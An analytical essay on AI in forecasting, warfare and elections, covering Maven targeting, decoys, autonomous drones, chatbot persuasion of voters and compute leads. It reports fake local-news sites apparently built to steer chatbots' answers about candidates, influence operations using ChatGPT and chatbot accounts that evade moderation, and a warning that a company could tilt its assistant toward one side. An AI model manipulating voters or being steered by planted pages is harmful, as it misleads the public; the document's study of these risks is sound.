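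Other surprises happened even though the evidence was available. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was sure that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample signs that it intended to. In 1941 senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought such an attack too improbable. Better forecasts can't help a leader who ignores them. A system with a long record of success might be harder to dismiss, but wars are too rare for any system to build such a record by predicting them. *Promise of machine learning in violent conflict forecasting* gives Rwanda in 1994 as a case in which outsiders knew of the danger and failed to act, though it adds that many organisations also lacked the means to foresee it.

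The enemy's ability to react limits every forecaster. Brenner cites a paradox named after the intelligence scholar Michael Handel, in which the riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, and so the less risky it becomes. A defender's AI could learn this paradox, but the attacker's AI could learn it too. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux's similar argument that an adversary who learns of a forecast may change plans and make the forecast wrong. War games between language models can suggest reactions worth considering, but there are no real outcomes to score them against.

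Brenner goes too far in saying that the future is "not amenable to probabilistic quantification". People and AI systems have made probability forecasts of political events for years, and the best are clearly more accurate than giving every event the same probability. His cases are also all failures. When analysts correctly warn of an attack, the enemy may call it off, and few people write about wars that didn't happen. His cases therefore show that surprise is possible, but not how often better forecasts would prevent it.

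### Prediction and judgment

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why easier forecasting may not simplify decisions much. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, according to a summary by Georgia Tech. Judgment means deciding what to do in light of one's goals and values. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and so increases the value of good data and clear judgment, which may be scarce in war.

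A simple rule for putting an army on alert shows where judgment comes in:

go on alert if p × (loss the alert would prevent) > cost of the alert

If the alert costs $500 million and would prevent $10 billion in damage, the government should act on any p above 5 percent. Better AI can improve the estimates of both p and the damage. But it can't determine how many soldiers' lives a government should risk to keep a province. That is a value judgment, and two governments with the same perfect forecast could reasonably make it differently.

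Since 2022, Maven has gone from identifying targets to also proposing courses of action. Ranking targets by "strategic importance" requires judgments about what matters in the war, and officers who accept the ranking accept those judgments, perhaps without noticing. Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgment is therefore more useful for deciding what people should check than for predicting which tasks they will keep doing themselves.

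Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect data and judgment to become targets. If an army relies on automated sensing, its enemy has a strong reason to corrupt the sensor data.

### Decoys, jamming and changed routines

In 1944 the Allies used inflatable tanks and false radio traffic to make Germany expect the main landing at Calais. In Ukraine, both sides have set out dummy weapons to draw expensive missiles. Automated detection gives an enemy a more consistent target to fool, because a decoy that works against one copy of a model will probably work against every copy.

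Suppose an enemy has 20 missile launchers and 80 decoys, and a detector flags 90 percent of the launchers and 10 percent of the decoys. It flags 26 targets, of which 18 are real. If the enemy improves the decoys until the detector flags half of them, the detector flags 58 targets, and less than a third are real. The detector still finds 18 launchers, but the attacker needs more than twice as many missiles to destroy them.

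The usual defence against decoys is to combine sensors. A wooden launcher may look right from above but give off no heat or radio signals. Hvylya describes how Maven could match a Telegram post about a passing launcher with a satellite's detection of military radios. Faking both costs the enemy more, but it can still be done by writing a false post and placing a cheap transmitter beside a decoy. Combining sensors gives much better protection when the same trick can't fool them all.

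Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. According to Fortune (2026), armies have responded with drones that continue without human guidance when they lose the signal. Both Russia and Ukraine use some autonomous drones. Jamming no longer stops the attack, but the operator also can't call it off if the drone has chosen the wrong target. An expert quoted in the article thinks that adding AI to warfare multiplies errors by orders of magnitude, though this is an opinion and not a measurement.

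An enemy can also change its habits. If a model has learned that launchers travel at night in convoys of four, crews can travel singly by day or hide among civilian lorries. The defender can watch continuously and retrain the model, but retraining requires examples of the new behaviour, and the clearest ones come after an attack.

### What peacetime tests miss

Even a large, perfect test leaves room for many errors. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 300 perfect trials the limit is 1 percent, which would be 130 mistakes among 13,000 targets, assuming that the war resembles the test.

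Performance in an exercise usually won't carry over to war, because the enemy can influence what the sensors detect. An exercise can measure how quickly 20 people process a list of targets, but it can't easily measure how often they would be fooled. The officers playing the enemy don't know its best tricks, which a sensible enemy saves for a war. Training data have the same limitation. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Prediction Machines* gives the example of records of people driving Teslas, which are a poor guide to how soldiers drive tanks in battle.

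Armies can reduce the problem by paying a separate team to try to defeat their system, and to try again after each repair. The experiments on Go programs suggest that such a team would find serious weaknesses but not all of them. Armies also need to share the lessons with the people who need them. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, criticised the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors and commanders. Maven is now a central part of that effort. CSIS reports that the auditors found no framework for guiding it and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned".

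Test results also become outdated when the software changes. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", which would have removed its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Palantir says its software can work with other language models, but the Pentagon would have to repeat its tests on the replacement, since a different model may fail on different inputs.

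## The record in real campaigns: elections and influence operations

An election result shows whether a campaign won, but not which messages changed votes. In a persuasion experiment, researchers know who talked with a chatbot because they assigned people to it. A campaign that runs an online advert has only a rough idea of who saw it, and the people who watched to the end may have already liked the candidate. Voters also hear from the other side, journalists and friends. If a candidate gains two points in the week an advert runs, the cause could be the advert, a debate or a fall in petrol prices.

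### What ordinary campaigning achieves

Field experiments avoid much of this. A campaign takes a list of voters, picks some at random to visit or call, and later asks both them and the rest how they voted.

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. Nine new experiments in the same paper, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, also found an average effect of zero. Advertising may do slightly better. Hackenburg and colleagues cite 59 randomised experiments by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who tested adverts on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential election. The adverts had small but detectable effects, regardless of the message, the sender or the audience.

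Some campaigns do persuade voters. The canvassing group Working America ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters were still open to persuasion, then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing targets from polls, experience and intuition. AI might therefore help a campaign more by finding persuadable voters than by writing better messages.

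These results also suggest how much to discount the large effects from online experiments, where people are paid to pay attention. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive if it ran as a YouTube advert that viewers couldn't skip. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The researchers then compared the cost of adverts and chatbots:

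cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those reached who are persuaded

In the survey, the video still had an effect of about 5 points after five weeks. The researchers reduced this to 0.05 points by using the lowest expert estimate of how much of the effect survives in the real world, 1 percent. At 5 cents per viewing, adverts then cost $100 per persuaded voter, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots. But the chatbot figures assume that the whole survey effect survives. With the median expert estimate of 14 percent, adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If chatbot conversations lost as much of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, but the ranking of the two methods depends entirely on how much of each effect they assume survives.

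### Chatbots that text voters

Unlike an advert, a chatbot can persuade only people who reply to it. The same researchers paid for a Facebook and Instagram advert that offered $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If 130 million American adults saw the advert and responded at the same rate, it would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, assuming the conversations were as persuasive as those in the survey.

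Campaigns have since had similar response rates from text messages. In April 2026 a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot from the company Convos to support Chris Taylor, a liberal candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, but she might have won easily without the texts.

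Even a randomised test of the whole programme would have been unlikely to detect an effect. About 0.9 percent of recipients replied. If the chatbot won over 5 percent of those who replied, and the texts had no effect on anyone else, support among all recipients would rise by about 0.045 percentage points. Detecting that difference in an evenly divided electorate would take about 19 million voters in each group, several times the population of Wisconsin. The group could have learned more by randomly assigning the 10,000 people who replied, half to talk with the persuasive chatbot and half to get only practical information, such as polling hours. If it could have found out how all of them voted, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 percentage points.

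The result wouldn't apply to the other million, because people who choose to talk with a chatbot may be easier to persuade, as a referee notes in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

Long conversations are rarer still. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political estimates that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. By those estimates, 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have a long conversation, though the figures come from someone selling the service.

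Reply rates could fall as more campaigns adopt the method. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for over 100 in 2026. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, says political texting worked until campaigns overused it. Even before AI, texts raised turnout only slightly, according to a national field experiment during the 2018 midterms described in Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

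### The midterms of November 2026

Most of the AI that voters could see in the 2026 US midterms was in adverts. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). One advert showed the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians.

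KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The claim in its title that the adverts didn't sway voters is the opinion of strategists, who thought many of the adverts were too absurd or forgettable. In March, strategists and other experts had said that such adverts appeared to be effective, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Neither judgment included a measurement of the adverts' effect on votes.

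The election results can't show whether the adverts worked. Republicans did nearly all the spending, so a national swing against them would make the adverts look useless even if each one had helped a little. Individual races are no clearer. During the Republican Senate primary in Texas, an advert supporting Ken Paxton showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfakes (realistic but fabricated videos) of the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost. A campaign could get a useful answer by running an AI advert in some randomly chosen areas and a filmed advert with the same message in others.

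AI also makes adverts cheaper to produce, but this matters less when a campaign spends most of its money on airing them. If an advert costs $50,000 to film and $1 million to air, free production saves less than 5 percent. Small campaigns may gain more. Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning* describes a House candidate in California whose staff used AI to replace nearly all the software the campaign would otherwise have paid for. He also lost. The same article cites a survey in which 83 percent of strategists and consultants said they regularly used AI for their work, so simply using it can't give a campaign much advantage over its rivals.

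### Covert operations

Covert operations are harder to study than public adverts, which researchers can see. The organisers hide their identity, and investigators may find only part of what they did.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were using ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write articles in their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles were convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

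The number of stories measures output, not influence. Suppose outlets published all 100, each had 5,000 different readers, and each reader's opinion moved by one point. In a country with 50 million voters, average opinion would move by 0.01 points. An operation that published twice as many articles could still have the same effect if the same readers were split among them. To learn whether AI made such an operation more influential, researchers would need to know how many people read its articles before and after it adopted AI. They would also need to show articles from both periods to randomly chosen readers and measure how much their opinions changed.

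Conversation may be a more serious use of AI, since it produced the largest effects in the experiments. Covert operations now reportedly hold two-way text conversations with the public, according to evidence cited by Hackenburg and colleagues that includes a September 2026 threat report from Anthropic. Until recently, an organiser needed a paid worker for every few conversations, but one program can now run thousands of accounts that answer questions, agree with each other and change their wording to avoid detection.

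Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer and whistleblower, warns in The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) that operators can keep changing a post until some versions get past a platform's moderation. If each version has a 1 percent chance of getting through, and the chances are independent, 300 versions give a 95 percent chance that at least one gets through.

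Content that gets through may still reach few people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay by Ben Tappin, who worked on several of the chatbot experiments, points out that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content. A very persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. A thousand fake accounts with 20 readers each reach at most 20,000 people, and a single popular account can reach that many with one post.

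Platforms can also make the accounts expensive to keep. If operators replace every account that a platform removes, then

daily cost = number of accounts × cost of a new account / average days before removal

A network of 10,000 accounts costs $1,000 a day to maintain if each new account costs $1 and lasts ten days. If stricter identity checks raise the price of an account to $20 and faster takedowns cut its life to five days, the network costs $40,000 a day. A government could afford that, but many smaller groups could not. Identity checks do little against an operation that uses real people's accounts or, like the Iranian one, gets real outlets to publish its work.

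Other defences are uneven. According to The Straits Times, Meta and X label some AI-generated content but have replaced professional fact-checkers with notes from users. Newton (2026) reports in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* that AI companies set up election war rooms for the midterms. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can look for suspicious use, which gives it information that social media companies lack. But an operator can avoid this monitoring by running an openly available model on private computers. Researchers at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, found that most of the chatbots they tested couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had created the material themselves.

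### What a small effect adds up to

A rough estimate of AI's influence on an electorate needs only two numbers:

change in average opinion = share of voters reached × lasting effect on each

Suppose 5 percent of voters have a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and the effect after several months is the 1.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. Average opinion then moves by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points, not counting any reply from the other side. The rows below change one or both numbers and are illustrations, not forecasts.

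| Assumption | Share of voters reached | Lasting effect | Change in average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation, months before the vote | 5% | 1.9 points | 0.10 points |
| The same, at Vector Political's response rates | 0.5–2% | 1.9 points | 0.01–0.04 points |
| One conversation just before the vote | 5% | 12.9 points | 0.65 points |
| Three conversations whose effects add up fully | 5% | 5.7 points | 0.29 points |
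| A popular assistant argues for one side | 15% | 1.9 points | 0.29 points |

Timing makes the biggest difference, because the effect of a conversation on the eve of the vote has little time to fade. But every campaign wants voters' attention that week, so reaching 5 percent of them would be harder. The fourth row depends on whether the effects of repeated messages add up. Researchers and pundits have generally accepted that they do, but *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an assumption that needs testing. A second conversation could also repeat arguments the voter has already accepted or rejected.

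Small changes matter most in close races. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. If 5 percent of those voters had talked with a chatbot and 1.9 percent of that group had switched sides, 5,700 people would have changed their votes. But this calculation treats a shift in opinion on policies as if it were a shift in votes, and Americans' votes were much harder to move in the 2024 election experiment. Nobody can reliably predict which race will be that close, so a campaign would also have to pay for conversations in many states or districts to affect the right one.

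### Assistants that people already consult

In the last row of the table, voters start the conversation themselves, so nobody has to get them to reply. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections. AI summaries in search results reach more people. At least 38 percent of voters have received election information from one, according to Hindustan Times. But only 1 percent of people in a survey considered AI their most credible source on elections, The Standard reports.

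The estimate of 0.29 points assumes that an assistant argues for one side as hard as the experimental chatbots did, and that people listen for as long. Balanced answers seem to have much less effect. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californian voters either a chatbot based on the official voter guide or an ordinary digital guide before the November 2024 referendums. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether they reported voting or which side they took. Macdonald (2026) describes a similar result for young Americans without a party, who learned a lot from a neutral chatbot but were no more likely to adopt a party.

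Campaigns and outside groups therefore have a reason to influence what assistants tell people. Some of their methods are ordinary publicity, such as designing websites that AI can read easily, but others are deceptive. The cybersecurity firm VisionHeight found dozens of websites, apparently written by AI, that posed as local newspapers and were designed to get chatbots to give favourable coverage of certain congressional candidates. Such a site can influence an assistant without any human readers, as long as it appears in the search results the assistant uses. This is easier when few real newspapers have written about a candidate.

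Developers can block fake sites once somebody identifies them, and can give more weight to established sources. Favouring established sources is probably not enough, because the Iranian operation's stories appeared in real outlets. Researchers could measure the damage by asking an assistant the same questions with and without the suspect pages in its search results. They would also need to allow for mistakes that chatbots make anyway. In a test that Hindustan Times describes, leading chatbots gave wrong, incomplete or outdated answers to more than a quarter of basic questions about the midterms.

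The companies that run popular assistants have more direct influence than anyone who plants false pages. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could sway an election by deciding which positions its model will argue for, even if both campaigns have equal access to the model. For example, the model might argue forcefully for lower taxes but give a balanced summary when asked to argue for higher taxes. The company wouldn't need to buy adverts or create fake accounts, and an opposing campaign could not easily reach the same users to reply.

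Some people in the industry also have a stake in elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reportedly spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary, according to The Standard. This gives outsiders a good reason to check whether assistants favour the fund's candidates, though it isn't evidence that any do. They can ask an assistant for the best case for each candidate thousands of times and compare the length, accuracy and persuasiveness of the answers. If the answers depend on what the assistant remembers about each user, outsiders would have to repeat the test with accounts that have different histories, and only the company could see what the assistant told real voters.

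## Compute, cost and how fast rivals catch up

Funds, armies and campaigns can often rent the same AI models. A richer user can still gain an edge by running a model for longer on each question, or by getting a better model before anyone else. The value of either advantage depends on the task and on how soon rivals can afford to match it.

### What more compute buys

In forecasting, the returns to compute shrink quickly. *Forecasting AI Forecasting* describes a log-linear relationship that the creators of ForecastBench found between a model's accuracy and the compute used to train it:

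Brier score = a − b × log₁₀(training compute)

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore improves the score by the same amount, b. The same article estimates that the compute behind the largest models grew by a factor of 4.9 a year. Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the improvement in accuracy at about 0.016 Brier points a year in October 2025. If compute caused all of that improvement, b would be about 0.023. Developers also found better training methods over the same period, so b is probably lower. In persuasion, a tenfold increase in compute added about 1.8 points to a chatbot's effect on opinion.

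A more capable model isn't always a better forecaster. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared 65 bots that used the same prompt but different models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored 8.6 points above the average of its peers, and OpenAI's o3, which is eight months older, scored 8.5. GPT-5.1 came first with 11.3, but the margins of error overlap.

Longer reasoning seemed to help. GPT-5.2 scored 6.5 on its ordinary setting and 2.1 points more when it reasoned at length, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.7 points from longer reasoning. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, leading models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so the gain from longer reasoning equals two or three months of progress, though the margins of error for these scores overlap too.

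A better scaffold improved scores more. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat their underlying models by 5 to 11 points, a gain equal to roughly six to twelve months of progress. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of Metaculus's own simple bots reached the top ten.

The extra effort is cheap by the standards of a government or a fund. *OracleProto* (2026) reports spending $949.50 to have 27 model configurations each answer 300 questions three times, or about 4 cents per forecast, not counting searches. The top 15 prize-winning bots in the autumn Metaculus tournament cost about $1.40 per question. Scott Alexander's forecast about colds cost $8, about 200 times as much as an *OracleProto* forecast.

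Greater accuracy may not help a trader if the market price already contains the same information. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus Research, measured how much information leading models' forecasts added to the prices of busy prediction markets between July 2024 and May 2026. They added about 0.001 nats, a unit based on the natural logarithm, and the amount did not rise with scale. A bettor who staked the ideal amount would grow their money by about 0.1 percent per bet before fees, compared with 4 percent for the earlier trader who could buy contracts worth 64 cents for 50. Superforecasters added roughly ten times as much as the models, but that comparison rests on a single round of human forecasts. The data end before July 2026, when Cassi's system passed the superforecasters' median on market questions.

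### What bot makers' surveys show

Metaculus asks people who enter forecasting bots how they built them and compares the answers with the bots' scores. In autumn 2025, prize winners' bots made about 28 calls to a language model per question, compared with 7 for the others. Bots that used more research sources also tended to score higher (correlation 0.42).

The spring 2026 survey gave weaker results. Metaculus tested 33 features on up to 42 bots, and none was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without it, four passed the usual 5 percent threshold, though chance alone would produce one or two.

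| Feature | Correlation with score |
|---|---|
| Used GPT-5.4 for the final forecast | 0.42 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | 0.34 |
| Collected text directly from websites | 0.33 |
| Number of model calls per question | 0.20 |
| Number of research sources | 0.19 |
| Cost per question | 0.17 |
| Used the news service AskNews | 0.06 |
| Combined more than one model | −0.10 |
| Combined several forecasts | −0.19 |

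With so few bots, the true correlation for cost could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.46, so the survey can't rule out that spending more helps noticeably. Skilled teams may also spend more, in which case the correlation would partly reflect their skill.

The negative figures for combining forecasts are surprising, since 86 percent of the autumn winners did it. Metaculus tested this more directly by scoring teams of different numbers of bots against the professionals. The best bot scored −4.5 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew from ten to about 50 bots.

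One reason is that later members were less skilled. Another is that bots, like traders who share a model, make similar mistakes. At the error correlation of 0.5 used in the trading example, averaging five equally good forecasts cuts the typical error by 23 percent, and averaging fifty cuts it by 29 percent at ten times the cost.

Subscriptions to news and search services gave no clear advantage either. Over three seasons, Metaculus found no single search provider that consistently improved scores. Any competitor can buy these services, so the finding doesn't show how much exclusive data would help.

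### What compute can't supply

No calculation can increase the information a set of data contains about an outcome, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. If a foreign leader has left no trace of a decision to invade, any program must give the same probability of invasion as if the leader had decided against it, however long it runs. Similarly, a computer can generate a million artificial recessions from America's twelve real ones, but they can only contain patterns that were in the original data or that a programmer assumed.

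However, most organisations haven't extracted everything they could from the data they have. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes social secrets from technological ones. A cabinet's war plan is a social secret. AI might infer part of it from the officials' past behaviour or from patterns in military operations, but only if the plan has left some trace in them. A technological secret is a fact about the physical world, which a rival can discover without spying. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outside researchers found it independently years later. More compute could speed up that kind of discovery.

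More compute can also improve planning when the rules are known. If each side has ten plausible options at every step, checking all sequences of d steps takes 10^d calculations, so ten times as much compute lets a planner look only one step further ahead. Pruet and colleagues point out that some operations contain traps, which are moves that look attractive unless the planner checks enough steps ahead. For example, moving fuel to a forward base may speed up the next advance but leave the army stranded three moves later. One more step of planning helps only if it reveals the trap, but then it makes a great difference. The planner must also identify the enemy's options correctly, which is harder in war than in chess.

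### How long a better model stays ahead

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, show roughly how quickly the most advanced capabilities become widely available. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

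Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a newer estimate. For each open-weight model, he finds the first public closed model that scored at least as well and counts the days between them. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. The gap grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. None had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had reached 93 days.

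The answer also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, which the table combines with Raschka's.

| What the comparison measures | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General capability, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
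| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General capability, Raschka | December 2026 | 93 days |
| The same, best American open-weight model, Raschka | December 2026 | 177 days |

The real gaps may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the gap is almost twice what the public ones show, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight months. Part of the difference may instead arise because some companies that host open-weight models run them badly.

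In forecasting, the gap between open-weight and leading models depends on how much of the work the model has to organise for itself. On Metaculus's single prompt, the open-weight DeepSeek 3.2 came fifth, 1.4 points behind GPT-5.2. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) set a harder task, in which agents moved day by day through a replay of the news from January to March 2026, searching for articles and revising forecasts of 330 events. GPT-5.5 did best, with its top answer right 25 percent of the time. The open-weight models, running on standard software, scored worse than if they had made no forecasts at all. Better software made their scores positive, so a rival with a weaker model can close some of the gap by improving the software that runs it.

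On some financial tasks there may be no gap left. *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. But the live trading contests showed that good research doesn't guarantee good trades.

Prices fall as rivals catch up. Epoch AI's list includes an analysis of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from January 2025 that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. A similar saving would cut a fund's bill for updating ten thousand forecasts an hour from $80,000 to about $2,700. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the best models within a year. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports further price cuts from DeepSeek and MiniMax in October 2026, with MiniMax claiming a 70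 percent reduction.

The field of specialised forecasting systems has also become crowded. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026 that 17 entries placed above superforecasters in its preliminary ranking for dataset questions, up from just one until very recently.

### A race measured in microseconds

High-frequency trading firms spend heavily on faster computers and shorter cables to stay ahead of rivals who keep catching up. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on another for an instant, and the first trader to reach them makes a profit.

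When high-speed traders race to act on the same price, ordinary trading data record only the winner. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include the failed attempts. In 2015, each stock in the FTSE 100 index of large companies had about one race per minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth half a tick, a tick being the smallest amount by which a price can move. The researchers estimate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

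An earlier study by Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim tracked one such opportunity, between a share-index future in Chicago and a matching fund in New York. Its typical duration fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity stayed about the same. Each firm had to keep buying faster equipment to maintain its share of the profits.

No fast firm could stay ahead of the others for long, but their advantage as a group was more durable, since few outsiders could afford to join. Six firms accounted for over 80 percent of both the wins and the losses in London. Something similar could happen in AI if a few companies keep overtaking one another while everyone else remains months behind.

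### Four months of lead

At the October 2025 rate of progress, a four-month lead in forecasting equals about 0.005 Brier points. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation, a ministry would need about 2,800 independent questions to confirm such a lead. Progress has since been faster, but a good scaffold still improves forecasts by more than four months of model development does.

What matters to a user is the lead in use:

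lead in use = lead in models + rival's time to adopt − own time to adopt

In trading, adoption can take days and profits arrive within seconds or months. The firm in the earlier example, which makes $90 million a year without competitors, would earn $30 million during a four-month lead. An election campaign has to get most of its benefit before election day, so a four-month lead covers an American autumn campaign if it begins in July but is useless if it begins in December.

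Armed forces often take years to buy and introduce equipment. By the time one side's model enters service, a rival will usually have an equally good one, so how quickly each side adopts its model matters far more than who had it first. If one army needs two years to adopt a model and its rival needs six, the faster army will have its model in service 52 months earlier if it starts four months ahead, and 44 months earlier if it starts four months behind. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it.

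### How a lead could last

A company or state with data that nobody else can get might keep a lasting lead even if rivals match its public models. In the large British persuasion experiment, training on past conversations made chatbots more persuasive, so a company with millions of private conversations might gain more. This evidence is indirect, because rivals could collect their own conversations and the experiment didn't test how much each additional million would add. There is no comparable public measurement for exclusive financial or military data.

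A developer can also keep its best model for internal use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached their published scores earlier with private models. If a company used a model for three months before releasing it, the 93-day gap would really be about six months. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know when a private model first reached a given score.

The most ambitious argument is that a lead could compound if AI speeds up AI research. Suppose both sides follow the same path, one of them some months later, and capability doubles at regular intervals:

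leader's capability / follower's capability = 2^(lead / doubling time)

If capability doubles every four months, a four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable as its rival. If AI research becomes so fast that capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 16 times as capable. Pruet and colleagues contrast this possibility, in which a small lead suddenly becomes decisive, with gradual improvement in capability as resources grow. They also warn that a state facing a rival's decisive lead has a reason to attack before the rival can use it.

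The open-weight gap has stayed at roughly three to four months on the general measures. That neither confirms nor refutes this argument, because under the formula the difference in capability can grow while the delay stays the same. Followers may shorten the delay by using AI in their own research or by training on the leader's outputs. The leader's extra capability can't remove irreducible error, so it might bring little benefit in forecasting even if it were decisive in engineering. Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

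The main example is the submarine. Britain, France, the United States and Russia rely on submarines that are hard to find, so that no enemy could destroy all their nuclear weapons in a first strike. A sensor could find a submarine by the magnetic disturbance of its hull, without anyone having to predict the captain's choices. Superconductors can detect very small disturbances, but they need extreme cooling. Researchers are using AI to look for better materials that could make such sensors practical.

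Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040, scientists would have made as much progress as the old rate would have produced in a century. The last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have begun its first deployment, but the sensors available to find it would already be fifty years ahead of those expected when it retires. A navy can't replace such a fleet in four months, so the advantage could last for years even if the other side soon had the same AI.

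This is a hypothetical case from a company that sells AI, and the tenfold acceleration is an assumption. According to the paper, nobody has confirmed a breakthrough in high-temperature superconductors from generative AI. The paper also quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that better predictions from wrong theories might slow science down. Even with a successful design, a navy would need to build the sensors and place them across large areas of ocean, giving its rivals time to notice and work on quieter hulls, decoys or other ways to protect their weapons.
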